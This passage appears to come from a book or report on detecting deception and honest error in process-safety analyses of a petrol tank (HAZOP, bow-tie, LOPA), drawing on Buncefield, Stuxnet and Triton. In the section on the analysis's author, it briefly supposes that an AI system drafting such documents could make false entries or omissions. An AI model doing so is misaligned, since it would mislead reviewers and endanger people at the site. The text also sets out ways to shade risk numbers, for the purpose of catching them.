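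Falsified live readings are harder to notice because people tend to assume that instruments are unbiased. Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an early version that raised the gas pressure inside the plant's centrifuges. During the attack, it replayed 21 seconds of recorded sensor values in a loop, so both the operators' screens and the alarm software received normal readings. Langner found that only the pressure attack used this trick, although many accounts attribute it to Stuxnet as a whole. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges, and Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets. It is unclear how much damage either version did.

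A HAZOP team that asks how often the tank has risen above its alarm level will probably get the answer from the depot's control system. If someone has altered that record, or the gauge sticks, the answer may wrongly be "never". The pipeline operator has its own meter, though, and the volume it pumped should match the rise in the tank. Comparing the two would catch either a stuck gauge or a false record.

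The calculation case came to light in April 2026, when the security firm SentinelOne described fast16, a piece of malware from 2005 that tampers with the results of high-precision calculation software. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also spreads by itself, to produce equivalent wrong answers across an entire facility. An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer might therefore get the same wrong figure and feel reassured. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks a state was almost certainly behind it, and few fuel depots face a state adversary. But a consultant can achieve much the same by entering too high a wind speed in the vapour simulation, which makes the cloud disperse sooner. Anyone who reruns the consultant's file will get the same wrong result. A useful second run would start again from the weather records and the dimensions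 of the tank, preferably on another organisation's computers.

### One row for the tank

The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP*, ICI had concluded that the quality of its existing reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team. The new method fixed the questions and their order. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says it is now the most commonly used method of its kind in the world.

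The team first chooses a node, in this case the tank and its inlet line, and agrees on the design intent. It then combines a guideword with a parameter, such as "more" with "level", and lists whatever could cause that deviation. For each cause, it works out what would happen if no safeguard acted, and then which safeguards would act. It ranks the risk, usually on a grid of severity against likelihood. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends a change and assigns the action to someone, who later reports it complete. The table shows one finished row, with its entries listed vertically, and gives a way to falsify each entry and a check that would detect the falsification.

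| Worksheet column | Entry for the tank | How it could mislead | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Tank and inlet line, from the site boundary valve | The boundaries leave a length of pipe in no node at all | Colouring each node on the drawing and looking for uncoloured pipe |
| Design intent | Receive petrol at up to 550 cubic metres an hour and store it below the alarm level | The true flow is sometimes higher | The pipeline company's delivery records |
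| Deviation | More level | The team never considered it | The full list of guidewords and parameters |
| Cause | Gauge sticks during filling | The entry calls a frequent fault rare, or other causes are missing | The maintenance log, for this cause; nothing in the worksheet, for the others |
| Consequence | Petrol overflows, the vapour ignites, several people die | The entry stops at a pool of petrol | Accident reports from similar depots, or a separate calculation |
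| Safeguards | High-level alarm with operator response; independent high-level trip | The equipment does not exist, does not work or shares a part with the cause | The drawing, the test records and a test at the tank |
| Risk ranking | Severity 5 out of 5, likelihood 2 out of 5 | The likelihood should be 3 | Failure data, in part; the rest is the analyst's word |
| Recommendation | Find out why the gauge sticks | The action is cheap and will not solve the problem | Published guidance, in part; the rest is the analyst's word |
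| Action status | Complete | Nobody did the work | The investigation report and the repair order |

This row is wrong to list the alarm as a safeguard against this cause, because the alarm relies on the gauge. Someone who read only the worksheet could easily miss the mistake, since a high-level alarm is a good safeguard against most other causes of overfilling. The drawing shows that the alarm and the gauge are the same instrument.

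*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) systematically compared the safeguards in 16 HAZOP worksheets from oil and gas facilities in Indonesia with those on the corresponding drawings. It sorted the safeguards into control systems, alarms that need a human response, automatic safety functions and mechanical devices such as relief valves. The completeness of the worksheets varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and the consistency of the method. The study looked for safeguards that the worksheets had left out, but the same method would also find safeguards that a worksheet credits and the drawing lacks. However, it only establishes whether the two documents agree. A technician who disconnects a trip does not usually update the drawing, so somebody still has to test the trip.

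The risk ranking is the easiest entry to bias. Each step on a typical likelihood scale covers a wide range, perhaps a factor of ten, and two competent teams can honestly differ by a step. If a likelihood of 3 would require a new trip and a likelihood of 2 would not, that step may be worth a great deal of money. A reviewer can ask for the failure data behind the number, or check what likelihood the same team gave the same type of gauge on a tank where no expensive change was at stake. Counting the rows that fall just below the level that requires action may also help. One such row proves nothing, but if most of the expensive problems in the study are there, the reviewer should ask how the team chose its numbers.

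False completion is common even without malice. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists failing to follow up actions, and improperly refusing them, among ten common faults in hazard analyses. False completion is also among the easiest things to check, because real work on a gauge leaves an order, an invoice or a changed part, which the reviewer can compare with the wording of the action.

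### Why a missing row is harder to find

Each of these checks starts from a written statement. "Independent high-level trip" names a piece of equipment, and a reviewer can look for it without knowing much about fuel depots. But if the worksheet has no row for a rise in pipeline flow, the reviewer has to think of that possibility unaided. Checking 400 entries is also tedious but finite, whereas a search for missing hazards has no obvious stopping point.

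The guidewords reduce this problem. If the tank and its surroundings make up ten nodes, and 20 combinations of guideword and parameter make sense for each, the study should cover 200 deviations, and a clerk could confirm that it does. This works only if the team writes down every deviation, including those for which it found nothing. Some teams save time by recording only the deviations that matter, so a reader cannot tell which of the others they dismissed and which they never discussed. A duty holder can require a full record. An analyst who wants to avoid discussing the rise in flow must then write an entry such as "more flow: no credible cause", which the pipeline company's delivery records would contradict.

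Even a full record does little to reveal a missing cause. "More level" is a single deviation, but nobody can write a complete list of its causes. A worksheet that lists a stuck gauge, a wrongly opened valve and a distracted operator looks thorough, and nothing in it would show that a fourth cause was missing. The safety specialist Paul Baybutt has published a critique of the method. Primatech's summary of it mentions the lack of guidance on identifying causes, the limitations of guidewords, the difficulty of considering several deviations at once, and the way deviations propagate. Baybutt was writing about weaknesses that trouble honest teams. An analyst who wants to leave something out would probably benefit most from the lack of guidance on causes.

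HAZOP has some useful repetition. An overfill can appear as "more level" in the tank, "more flow" in the inlet line, and "no flow" in the line that empties the tank. To hide a major accident completely, an analyst would have to suppress every such row, since a reviewer might notice one that remained. Hiding one cause of the accident is much easier, especially for an analyst who also draws the boundaries between nodes. If the pump that raises the flow is in one node and the tank is in another, each node's rows can be accurate while nobody connects the two.

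A reviewer looking for missing causes needs a list that the analyst did not write. HSE's typical accident initiators for fuel storage, described earlier, are one such list, and the depot's maintenance log is another. Every type of fault in the log should appear as a cause somewhere in the worksheet, or the team should be able to explain why it is harmless. This check is dull and needs little expertise. It cannot find a hazard that has never occurred before, and a second team is probably the best way to find one.

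### What the meeting protects

The team for the tank might consist of a process engineer, an instrument engineer, a maintenance technician and an operator who has filled the tank on night shifts. A leader chairs the sessions and a scribe writes the worksheet. Companies bring these people together for their knowledge, and the analyst cannot control what they will mention. If the technician knows that the trip is disconnected, the analyst has to persuade the technician to keep quiet or hope that nobody asks about it.

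The leader and the scribe have more influence over the result than anyone else in the room. A leader can hurry through an awkward node late in the afternoon, or rule a question outside the scope. A scribe can soften an entry after the meeting, so that "the trip often fails its test" becomes "trip requires periodic maintenance". The company can guard against this by displaying the worksheet as the scribe writes it and having every member sign the final version. Guarding against the leader is harder, but it helps if the leader comes from outside the site and the team can record disagreements in the worksheet. Whoever chooses the members can distort the study even more simply, by leaving out the operator who knows about the flow.

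A group can also keep a secret. When one worker at Sellafield admitted to falsifying the data, a second said he had known about it. Colleagues from a single site may all want to avoid a long shutdown, or may not want to get each other into trouble. An experienced operator from another depot would know less about this tank but would have less reason to stay silent.

Much of this protection depends on the team thinking up the causes itself, but many teams now start from a pre-filled table based on a library of standard causes, an earlier study or an AI draft. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, note that practitioners disagree about whether this is desirable. It saves time, and a good library may contain causes that the team would have forgotten. But it replaces the question "what could make the level rise too far?" with "is this row correct?". An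 operator who might have mentioned the night when the flow rose by more than half instead reads a row about a stuck gauge, agrees with it and waits for the next one. The draft can therefore mislead the team by omitting causes, even if every row in it is true.

The team also has less attention left if it must first strike out bad rows, and AI drafts may contain many. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) lists automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right, among the main ways AI support for HAZOP can fail. A better drafting tool could therefore make an individual false row more likely to survive, because people probably read less carefully when one row in a thousand needs correction than when nine in ten do.

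Park and colleagues developed a tool that fills in only part of the table. It takes the connected components and their data from the plant's electronic drawings and leaves the hazards for the team to write. This division seems sensible when the drafter may be adversarial, because the tool prefills only what a reviewer can check against the drawings. A team that wants to use a complete draft can still list its own causes for each deviation before opening it. This loses some of the time the draft saves, but any serious cause that the team found and the draft lacks is evidence about the draft's reliability.

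### How much honest teams miss

Even a good team with accurate documents will miss hazards. Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, was one of the earliest attempts to measure how many. It compared independent analyses of the same object with each other, with the results of other methods, and with accident records. The analyses yielded a lot of valuable information but had obvious deficiencies in identifying what contributes to accidents. Suokas attributed the omissions partly to HAZOP's guidewords, which prompt people to have ideas rather than working through every possibility as an algorithm would.

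Three years later, Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a databank, and judged which of the contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP, would have identified. The proportion was 55% overall, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human ones and only 33% for those in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. These figures are for the four methods together, and they reflect the evaluators' opinion of what an analysis would have found, which is weaker evidence than what a real team did find. Still, Park and colleagues report that when researchers check after an incident whether anyone had predicted it, they commonly find that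 only half of the important scenarios had been identified.

A much more favourable estimate comes from the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs. At several sites it had two equally expert teams study the same unit separately. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy has an interest in the method's reputation, and its comparison also leaves out hazards that both teams missed, which matters because similar teams have similar blind spots. Studies of accidents have the opposite bias, because if a HAZOP identifies a hazard and the company removes it, there is no accident to study. The true miss rate for major hazards is therefore probably somewhere between 5% and 50%.

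The Process Improvement Institute considers all this minor compared with another gap. It says 70% to 80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, for example during start-up, shutdown or maintenance on a running plant, yet more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not cover those conditions properly. A HAZOP can therefore be excellent on everything it covers and still miss most major accidents. The usual reason for the gap is that the client did not agree to cover those conditions or the team chose not to.

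The most detailed case concerns the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertilizer plant. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that a fully qualified HAZOP team studied the system before it started up, that independent reviewers looked for gaps, and that the study produced 436 actions. The study still missed the need to shut off a seal gas supply valve when another unit, the methanator, tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Researchers later gave the same pre-start-up information to a team using STPA, the rival method from the previous section. That team identified the cause without knowing about the fire, with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

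The comparison is fairly weak evidence that STPA is superior in general, because Leveson developed STPA and the comparison covers only one plant. HAZOP had also already missed the cause of an accident there, so on that point STPA could only match it or do better. The comparison is still strong evidence that a well-run HAZOP can miss something important, because critics cannot blame a poor team or a missing review. The other omissions Leveson lists are also relevant to the tank. They include untested assumptions about how operators behave, missing logic in automatic controls, and common causes that defeat equipment that was supposed to be independent.

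Other accident research has reached similar conclusions. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) uses US Chemical Safety Board investigations to show that misapplied analyses left hazards undetected or unappreciated. MacGregor's *Results Matter*, which compares HAZOP with another method in three cases, also cites incident findings that reviews miss a significant number of hazards.

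### How honest omissions hide deliberate ones

Suppose petrol overflows at the depot after pipeline flow rises, and investigators find that the worksheet never mentioned such a rise. An analyst hiding that hazard would always have left it out, while an honest team would have left it out at the rate honest teams miss hazards of that kind. The omission therefore multiplies the odds of deceit by one divided by that rate.

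If the investigators started with a 1% suspicion that someone wanted this hazard hidden, and honest teams miss only 5% of such hazards, the omission should raise their suspicion to about 17%. If honest teams miss half, it should rise only to about 2%. Suokas and Pyy's methods would have missed two thirds of the hazards in the management category, so for one of those it should rise to about 1.5%. An analyst who said "we just didn't think of it" would very likely be telling the truth, and a dishonest one could say the same with little risk.

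Deceptive analysts also have some choice about what to omit. The least suspicious omissions are maintenance errors and mistakes by tired supervisors or confused operators, because honest teams miss those most often. At a depot like Buncefield, these are also among the most important hazards. Reviewers would notice a missing pump, but few would be surprised if the study didn't mention that a switch's test lever might be left in the wrong position.

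Investigators can judge an omission better if they have more than the final worksheet. An honest team has little reason to delete a serious hazard without a note, so a row that disappears between drafts is much stronger evidence of deliberate omission than a row that nobody ever wrote. This is a good reason to keep every dated draft, including those from an AI system, where the analyst cannot edit them. Comparing several studies by the same analyst can also show whether the omissions are mainly hazards that were expensive to fix.

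Deliberate omissions stand out more when there are fewer honest ones, and the obvious place to start reducing honest omissions is start-up and shutdown, which most studies leave out. As long as that is normal, an analyst who knows of a danger during start-up can hide it by proposing the usual scope, without falsifying any entries. The client will probably accept that scope because it is cheaper.

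## Bow-tie diagrams and the arithmetic of barriers

A HAZOP worksheet lists the causes of an overflow under several nodes, and few managers will read 400 rows to collect them. A bow-tie diagram puts them on one page. LOPA then takes one path at a time and estimates a frequency that the company can compare with a target. Even if the worksheet is complete, an analyst can mislead at this stage by drawing one barrier as several or by choosing favourable numbers.

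### The tank on one page

For the petrol tank, the event in the middle of the bow-tie is "petrol overflows". Four lines lead to it from the left: the gauge sticks, an operator opens the wrong valve, the pipeline flow rises without warning, or a delivery is larger than the space left in the tank. Each line passes through two barriers, the operator's response to the alarm and the automatic trip. On the right, three lines lead to a pool fire, a vapour cloud explosion and polluted groundwater. The barriers on this side include the retaining wall, the ban on ignition sources near the tank and the firewater system.

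A bow-tie diagram gives each barrier its own box, but the usual layout does not show whether two boxes depend on the same part. An analyst could truthfully draw three boxes for Buncefield's "user high", "high" and "high-high" alarms, and a reader would see three barriers, although one stuck gauge was enough to silence all three alarms. The diagram can also make a dangerous barrier look harmless. A firewater pump belongs on the right-hand side, with the barriers that limit consequences, but the COMAH Competent Authority thinks a spark from the pump starting probably ignited the Buncefield cloud.

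### Multiplying along a line

A bow-tie shows which barriers exist, but not whether they are good enough. Safety Solutions (2020), a consultancy, lists LOPA among the techniques for judging that. King (2015), in *LOPA*, describes four things to identify: the hazardous event, its causes, the independent barriers, and any further conditions that must hold, such as ignition. The analyst then gives each a number and multiplies:

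*accident frequency = cause frequency × failure probability of each independent barrier × probability of each further condition*

Suppose a delivery too large for the tank arrives 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The alarm and operator together fail one time in ten, the trip fails one time in a hundred, and the petrol vapour ignites one time in ten. The frequency of an explosion or fire is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. If the company's target for this cause is 0.00001 a year, the tank just meets it.

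When the target covers the whole event, the analyst repeats the calculation for every cause and adds the results. King gives an example with three causes, which occur 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 times a year and face the same barriers. The total is 0.00045 a year, and the most frequent cause contributes 0.0003 of it. An analyst who left that cause out would cut the calculated total by two thirds while still reporting correct figures for the other two.

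Engineers often run the calculation backwards to find how reliable the trip must be. Without the trip, the tank's figure is 0.001, so the trip may fail at most one time in a hundred. UKOPA (2008), the association of British pipeline operators, records that a task group proposed LOPA for this purpose after Buncefield. Each favourable number elsewhere in the calculation then allows the company to buy a cheaper trip. If the analyst assumed that the vapour would always ignite, the trip could fail at most one time in a thousand.

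Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one holds when everything earlier in the line has already gone wrong. The trip's 0.01 has to be its chance of failing when a delivery is too large and the operator has missed the alarm. This is what "independent" means in LOPA, and it is easy to get wrong.

### Small shadings and shared parts

The table shows what happens to the tank's figure when the numbers or the independence are false.

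| Case | Cause, per year | Alarm and operator | Trip | Ignition | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the analyst presents it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Every true value is three times higher | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.0008 |
| The cause is a stuck gauge, which also silences the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| The trip takes its level from the same gauge | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

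In the second row, the analyst has understated each of four numbers by a factor of three, so their product is 81 times too low. A reviewer who checks the entries one by one and accepts anything within a factor of three will approve the calculation.

The last row is far worse, though every number in the analyst's version might be a fair average for equipment of its kind. The gauge, the alarm and the trip share one sensor. Its failure lets the tank overfill and disables both the alarm and the trip, so neither barrier earns any credit and the true frequency is a thousand times the target. The analyst's false claim is that the barriers are independent, an assumption that doesn't appear in the arithmetic.

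Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several barriers that the analysis counted as independent. Even partial dependence can matter. Suppose the trip has its own sensor but shares a power supply with the alarm, and the supply is dead on one occasion in 200. If the two barriers were independent, both would fail on one occasion in 1,000. The shared supply raises that to about six in 1,000, so the accident frequency also rises about sixfold. Simple LOPA has no term for such a fault. Safety Solutions recommends a fault tree, which diagrams the combinations of failures that lead to an accident and can show a shared part as a single cause. Whoever draws the tree still has to be told that the part is shared.

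This error is common in practice. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPAs that fuel depot operators had submitted to HSE after Buncefield. Many failed to show that their barriers were independent, and often two barriers seemed to share a level sensor or a controller. One LOPA counted the gauge as both a cause of overfilling and a protection against it. None explained how the analyst had arrived at the list of causes. Like a missing HAZOP row, a shared sensor that a LOPA omits is therefore poor evidence of deceit, because honest analysts make the same omission too often.

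### Buncefield against the formula

At Buncefield, the gauge and the high-level switch did not share a sensor and failed for separate reasons, although the accident is often cited as a case of two barriers failing together. Judged on hardware alone, the switch was independent of the gauge.

The assumed failure rates were the bigger problem. Chambers and colleagues note that analysts commonly assume, without giving evidence, that a tank gauge fails about once in ten years. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year, roughly 500 times the assumed rate. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, calls this an underlying systematic fault because the sticking returned after every repair visit. A generic failure rate describes gauges that fail occasionally and work properly after repair, so it does not apply to a gauge with an undiscovered defect.

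Supervisors also relied on the alarms to control filling, and sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm deliberately. An alarm that operators use to end routine deliveries is part of normal operation, so it cannot also count as the barrier a LOPA would credit when normal operation fails. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the switch above the alarm on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not fit a new switch until July. Another busy petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months.

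The contractor that installed the switch also maintained the gauge, and the same poorly kept fault log covered both. The COMAH Competent Authority observes that the gauge's unreliability and the switch's condition each left the site more dependent on the other device, and that management never looked at the two together. UKOPA quotes the official recommendation that followed, for automatic overfill protection "physically and electrically separate" from the gauge. That would prevent a shared sensor, but it would not stop one contractor from neglecting both systems, or a malicious one from disabling both.

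### How far honest analysts disagree

Whether a reviewer would notice a threefold shading depends on how much honest analysts differ. The European project ASSURANCE measured this between 1998 and 2001 by having seven teams, including HSE, research institutes and a consultancy, analyse the same ammonia storage plant. The teams had the same documents, a joint site visit and answers to their questions. The plant stayed anonymous, so nobody had much to gain from a low figure. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

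Six teams estimated frequencies for the same eleven accidents. For some accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest, partly because the teams made different assumptions. For one pipe, they assumed lengths between 10 and 900 metres. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After agreeing on assumptions |
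|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Agreeing on the facts nearly eliminated the teams' disagreement about the pipe but barely reduced it for the truck's unloading arm. One team had divided the unloading-arm accident into four causes, including a truck that moves off too early and a badly connected flange. Data existed for only one of the four, so the team guessed the others, and the guesses dominated its result. That team, which had included causes it could not look up, was the outlier. Leaving out causes that have no published failure rate lowers the figure, whether a team does so in good faith or to understate the risk. For the truck's tank, the gap widened because one team raised its estimate more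 than 600-fold.

Understating each of the tank's four numbers by a factor of three makes the result too low by a factor of 81. Even after agreeing on their assumptions, the ASSURANCE teams differed by more than a factor of 81 on four of the eleven accidents, and their figures covered only the release of ammonia, not its consequences. The comparison is imperfect because most of these accidents were rare ruptures rather than overfills with testable barriers. Still, a reviewer could not reject the understated calculation merely because another competent team's figure was 81 times higher.

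A run of low numbers doesn't prove much either. In the second round, one team gave the highest estimate for seven of the eleven accidents, and another gave or tied for the lowest on five. Teams sometimes took different figures from the same data source. Careful people can apparently lean one way throughout a study without any incentive to.

The teams agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. In the first round, all six thought the bursting of a truck's tank the least likely of the eleven, and four thought the accident with the ship's unloading arm the most likely. The seventh team, which gave no frequencies, counted how many independent events or failures each accident required. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the number of barriers is a poor guide to risk unless their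 quality is also judged, which is a good reason not to estimate risk by counting the barriers on a bow-tie.

The consequences were just as open to argument. For the sudden rupture of a pressurised ammonia tank, the teams' estimates of the distance within which the gas could kill ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the large refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole contents escaped at once, some assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed damage to 40% of the roof. An analyst who wanted a short distance could get one by choosing a favourable definition before calculating anything.

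Published ranges for LOPA inputs are wide too. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) lists some from standard reliability handbooks. A spring-loaded relief valve fails to open on 0.013% to 2.3% of demands, and a pressure sensor degrades between 0.00018 and 0.18 times a year, a thousandfold range. Bridges and Dowell, who were among LOPA's originators, say its results are never accurate to better than a factor of ten either way. They also call calculated risks below 0.0001 a year meaningless, because errors by the people who operate and maintain all the barriers probably outweigh everything else at that level. The tank's figure of 0.00001 is a tenth of that limit.

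### Shading or judgement

The tank passes because the analyst gave the alarm and operator a combined failure probability of 0.1. But if the alarm equipment fails one time in ten, and the operator misses one alarm in ten, the combination fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Nine of the 15 depot LOPAs used 0.19 for a barrier that relied on an operator, presumably for this reason. With 0.19, the tank's frequency is 0.000019 and it no longer passes. An analyst who knew this and still wrote 0.1 would be shading, but the worksheet would look the same if the analyst had copied 0.1 from a company table in good faith.

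The LOPA for one depot gave 0.0000008 accidents a year, below the target of 0.000001, so it recommended no new protection. The analyst had assumed a 0.6 probability of ignition. The LOPAs for three other depots in the sample used 0.8, which would have put the result just over the target. The sites differ, and 0.6 may well have been right. Across all 15 studies, the probability of ignition ranged from 0.03 to 0.9, and the total frequency of causes ranged from 0.0002 to nearly 12 a year.

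Chambers and colleagues found that the probabilities given for events such as ignition, or a person being nearby, lacked justification and tended to be lower than expected. As with the cost forecasts Flyvbjerg studied, the low values could come from optimism as easily as from deliberate understatement. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or better automatic overfill system, which is some evidence against a general wish to please clients, although clients may have expected to pay for one so soon after Buncefield.

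Bridges and colleagues have seen analysts add such factors "to simply force the calculation" to meet the target. When they reviewed about 200 of one client's scenarios, they found that roughly 90% of the uses of the probability that someone would be present were wrong, as were essentially all uses of "time at risk", the fraction of the year in which a failure would matter. In the tank example, the pipeline fills the tank for a fifth of the year, so an analyst making the "time at risk" mistake would multiply the frequency of gauge failures by 0.2. But a gauge that sticks while the tank is idle will still be stuck when filling starts, unless someone has noticed. The mistake sounds so reasonable that a reviewer can infer almost nothing from it about the analyst's motive.

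These factors suit an analyst who shades the numbers, because nobody can test them. A technician can test a trip every year, but no one can release petrol 100 times to see how often it ignites. Bridges and colleagues therefore advise companies never to take credit for ignition in LOPA. They would set looser targets in exchange, so their advice would not necessarily make a depot safer, but it would remove a number that an analyst can adjust without fear of contradiction. They are consultants with a method to defend, but their argument does not depend on their authority.

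Barriers that depend on people are almost as easy to overrate. King describes a LOPA that credited a high-temperature alarm with a failure probability of 0.1 in a scenario that could kill up to 16 people. The site's own manual listed the consequence of ignoring the alarm as "Small - Commercial" and did not tell the operator to shut off the heat. The operator would have had only a few minutes to respond anyway. King thinks a probability of 1.0, which gives the alarm no credit, would have been more reasonable. A reviewer could show that 0.1 was wrong by reading the manual, but nobody could check the choice between 0.6 and 0.8 that way.

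I doubt that a reviewer can identify shading from a single calculation.

The most direct remedy is to make the analyst's choice of numbers matter less. Someone who does not know which answer the site needs can choose them, or the company can fix them in a table before the study begins. The analyst can also repeat the calculation with less favourable values. If the tank still passes, it does not matter whether the original numbers were skewed in its favour. Only one of the LOPAs that Chambers and colleagues assessed included this check, and only for one variable.

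The ranking of scenarios by likelihood may also help the reviewer, since honest teams agree on it fairly well. If an analyst ranks overfilling far below events that other depots consider rarer, the reviewer can ask why. This check can expose an analyst who understates the likelihood of one expensive scenario, but not one who understates every scenario equally, because the ranking stays the same.

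LOPA is harder than it looks, even for honest analysts. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the official guidance that followed Buncefield, has an appendix of more than 40 pages on applying LOPA to the overflow of a single type of tank.

### Failures that someone chooses

Even when two barriers are not independent, random failures cannot disable both more often than the better one fails alone. If the trip really fails on only one in a hundred oversized deliveries, the tank's frequency cannot exceed 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, whatever the alarm and trip have in common.

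An attacker can break this limit. The trip's 0.01 probability of failure is an average over accidental demands, and it becomes 1 if someone disables the trip before starting the overfill. The same person can raise the alarm setting, as all control-room staff at Buncefield could. They can also wait for a windless night, when vapour collects, and bring a source of ignition. The accident rate then depends on how often someone tries and how often they succeed, not on the product of the four averages. One attempt in 1,000 years with an even chance of success would add 0.0005 accidents a year, 50 times the figure in the LOPA. Nobody has a sound basis for that rate of attempts, and it may depend on what the attacker learns about the defences, as Brown and Cox argued about terrorism.

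Adding barriers helps less against an attacker than against random faults. If faults are random, another independent barrier that fails one time in ten cuts the accident frequency tenfold. But an attacker who already controls the network may need only a few more minutes to defeat another barrier on it.

A deceptive analyst can exploit average failure probabilities without altering the plant. A probability of 0.01 may be accurate for trips in general. If the analyst chooses to credit a particular trip because a technician has disconnected it, that figure does not apply, even though the citation for it is genuine.

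### Triton and the methods that allow for attackers

In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Like the tank's trip, these controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, were meant to shut the process down if it became dangerous. The attackers reached the computer that engineers used to program the controllers and tried to install malware now known as Triton. A physical key on each controller can block changes to its program, but staff had left the keys in the position that allows changes. This was an ordinary lapse, like the missing padlock at Buncefield, but at the Saudi plant attackers were looking for lapses they could exploit.

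Each controller contains three processors and acts on the majority output. This protects very well against random faults. If each processor fails independently one time in a hundred, at least two fail together only about three times in 10,000. But all three run the same program, so a successful change to that program would corrupt all of them, and they would agree on the wrong output. In August 2017 the attackers made a mistake, a comparison between the processors failed, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. An earlier shutdown, in June, was mistaken for an equipment fault. In 2022 American prosecutors unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute. Nobody has established what the attackers meant to do, but control of the safety system would have let them remove a barrier before causing the accident it was there to prevent.

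Engineers have adapted several methods to attacks of this kind. In one, a security review of a process hazard analysis, the team goes back through the finished HAZOP and checks for each row whether someone could bring about the cause through the computer network, and whether the same person could disable every safeguard. If both are possible and the consequences are severe, the team looks for a safeguard that an attacker cannot reach through any computer. In the tank example, the pipeline valve, the alarm and a programmable trip would all be vulnerable, but a purely mechanical float valve would not. The method improves on LOPA because the team considers what one attacker could do to all the barriers together and does not need to estimate how often attacks occur.

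STPA-Sec is the security version of STPA, the method that found the fertilizer plant's missing valve action in Leveson's comparison. The team diagrams who or what controls each part of the plant and what information each controller receives back. It then identifies commands that would be dangerous to give or withhold, and asks how an attacker could cause either. For the tank, the danger is that the trip fails to close the inlet valve when the level is high. An attacker might cause this by altering the trip's program, blocking its signal or feeding it a false level. STPA-Sec handles shared sensors and failures chosen by an attacker better than LOPA does, because it does not rely on multiplying probabilities.

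A cyber bow-tie adds attacks to the causes on the left of the usual diagram, with barriers such as passwords and separated networks. Some versions break each attack into the steps an intruder must complete, and rate deliberate and accidental causes on separate scales. The separate scales avoid mixing a guess about motives with a measured failure rate, but the diagram still may not show that several barriers depend on the same computer.

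### The author of the analysis

All three methods address attacks on the plant but not deception by the analyst. In the security review, a team member decides whether an attacker could reach each safeguard. If that person falsely writes that the trip has no network connection, the team doesn't examine that row any further. The review also starts from the HAZOP, so it misses any hazard the HAZOP left out. In STPA-Sec, the person who draws the control structure can omit a maintenance contractor's remote connection, and a bow-tie's author can leave out the corresponding attack. An AI system that drafts any of these documents could make the same false entries and omissions.

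LOPA has one precaution against tampering. Bridges and colleagues list "access security" among the seven attributes a barrier needs to earn credit. This means locks and procedures that make unauthorised changes less likely. The alarms at Buncefield would have failed this requirement. However, the requirement covers only the alarm setting in the control room, and LOPA has no equivalent safeguard for the failure probability of 0.1 in the spreadsheet.

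A reviewer can find which claims a dishonest author would gain most from falsifying by setting each factor to 1 in turn and seeing how far the result moves. Removing credit for the trip raises the tank's calculated frequency a hundredfold, to 0.001. Removing either the alarm or the ignition factor raises it tenfold. The reviewer should therefore confirm the trip claim first, using evidence from someone other than the author, preferably a test at the tank. The reviewer should then check for any parts that the trip shares with the gauge, because a false claim of independence there would make the calculated frequency a thousand times too low.

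## The safety case as an argument

LOPA can show that the petrol tank meets its target if the trip fails only one time in a hundred, but it doesn't justify that figure. The safety case should justify it, with an argument that a reader can follow from a test certificate to the conclusion that the tank is safe to fill. An analyst can mislead through the inferences in that argument even if the certificate, the worksheet and the arithmetic are all correct.

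### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the trip will close the inlet valve". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test record. The argument is the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim, and authors often leave it out. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, says that too many safety cases are collections of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim.

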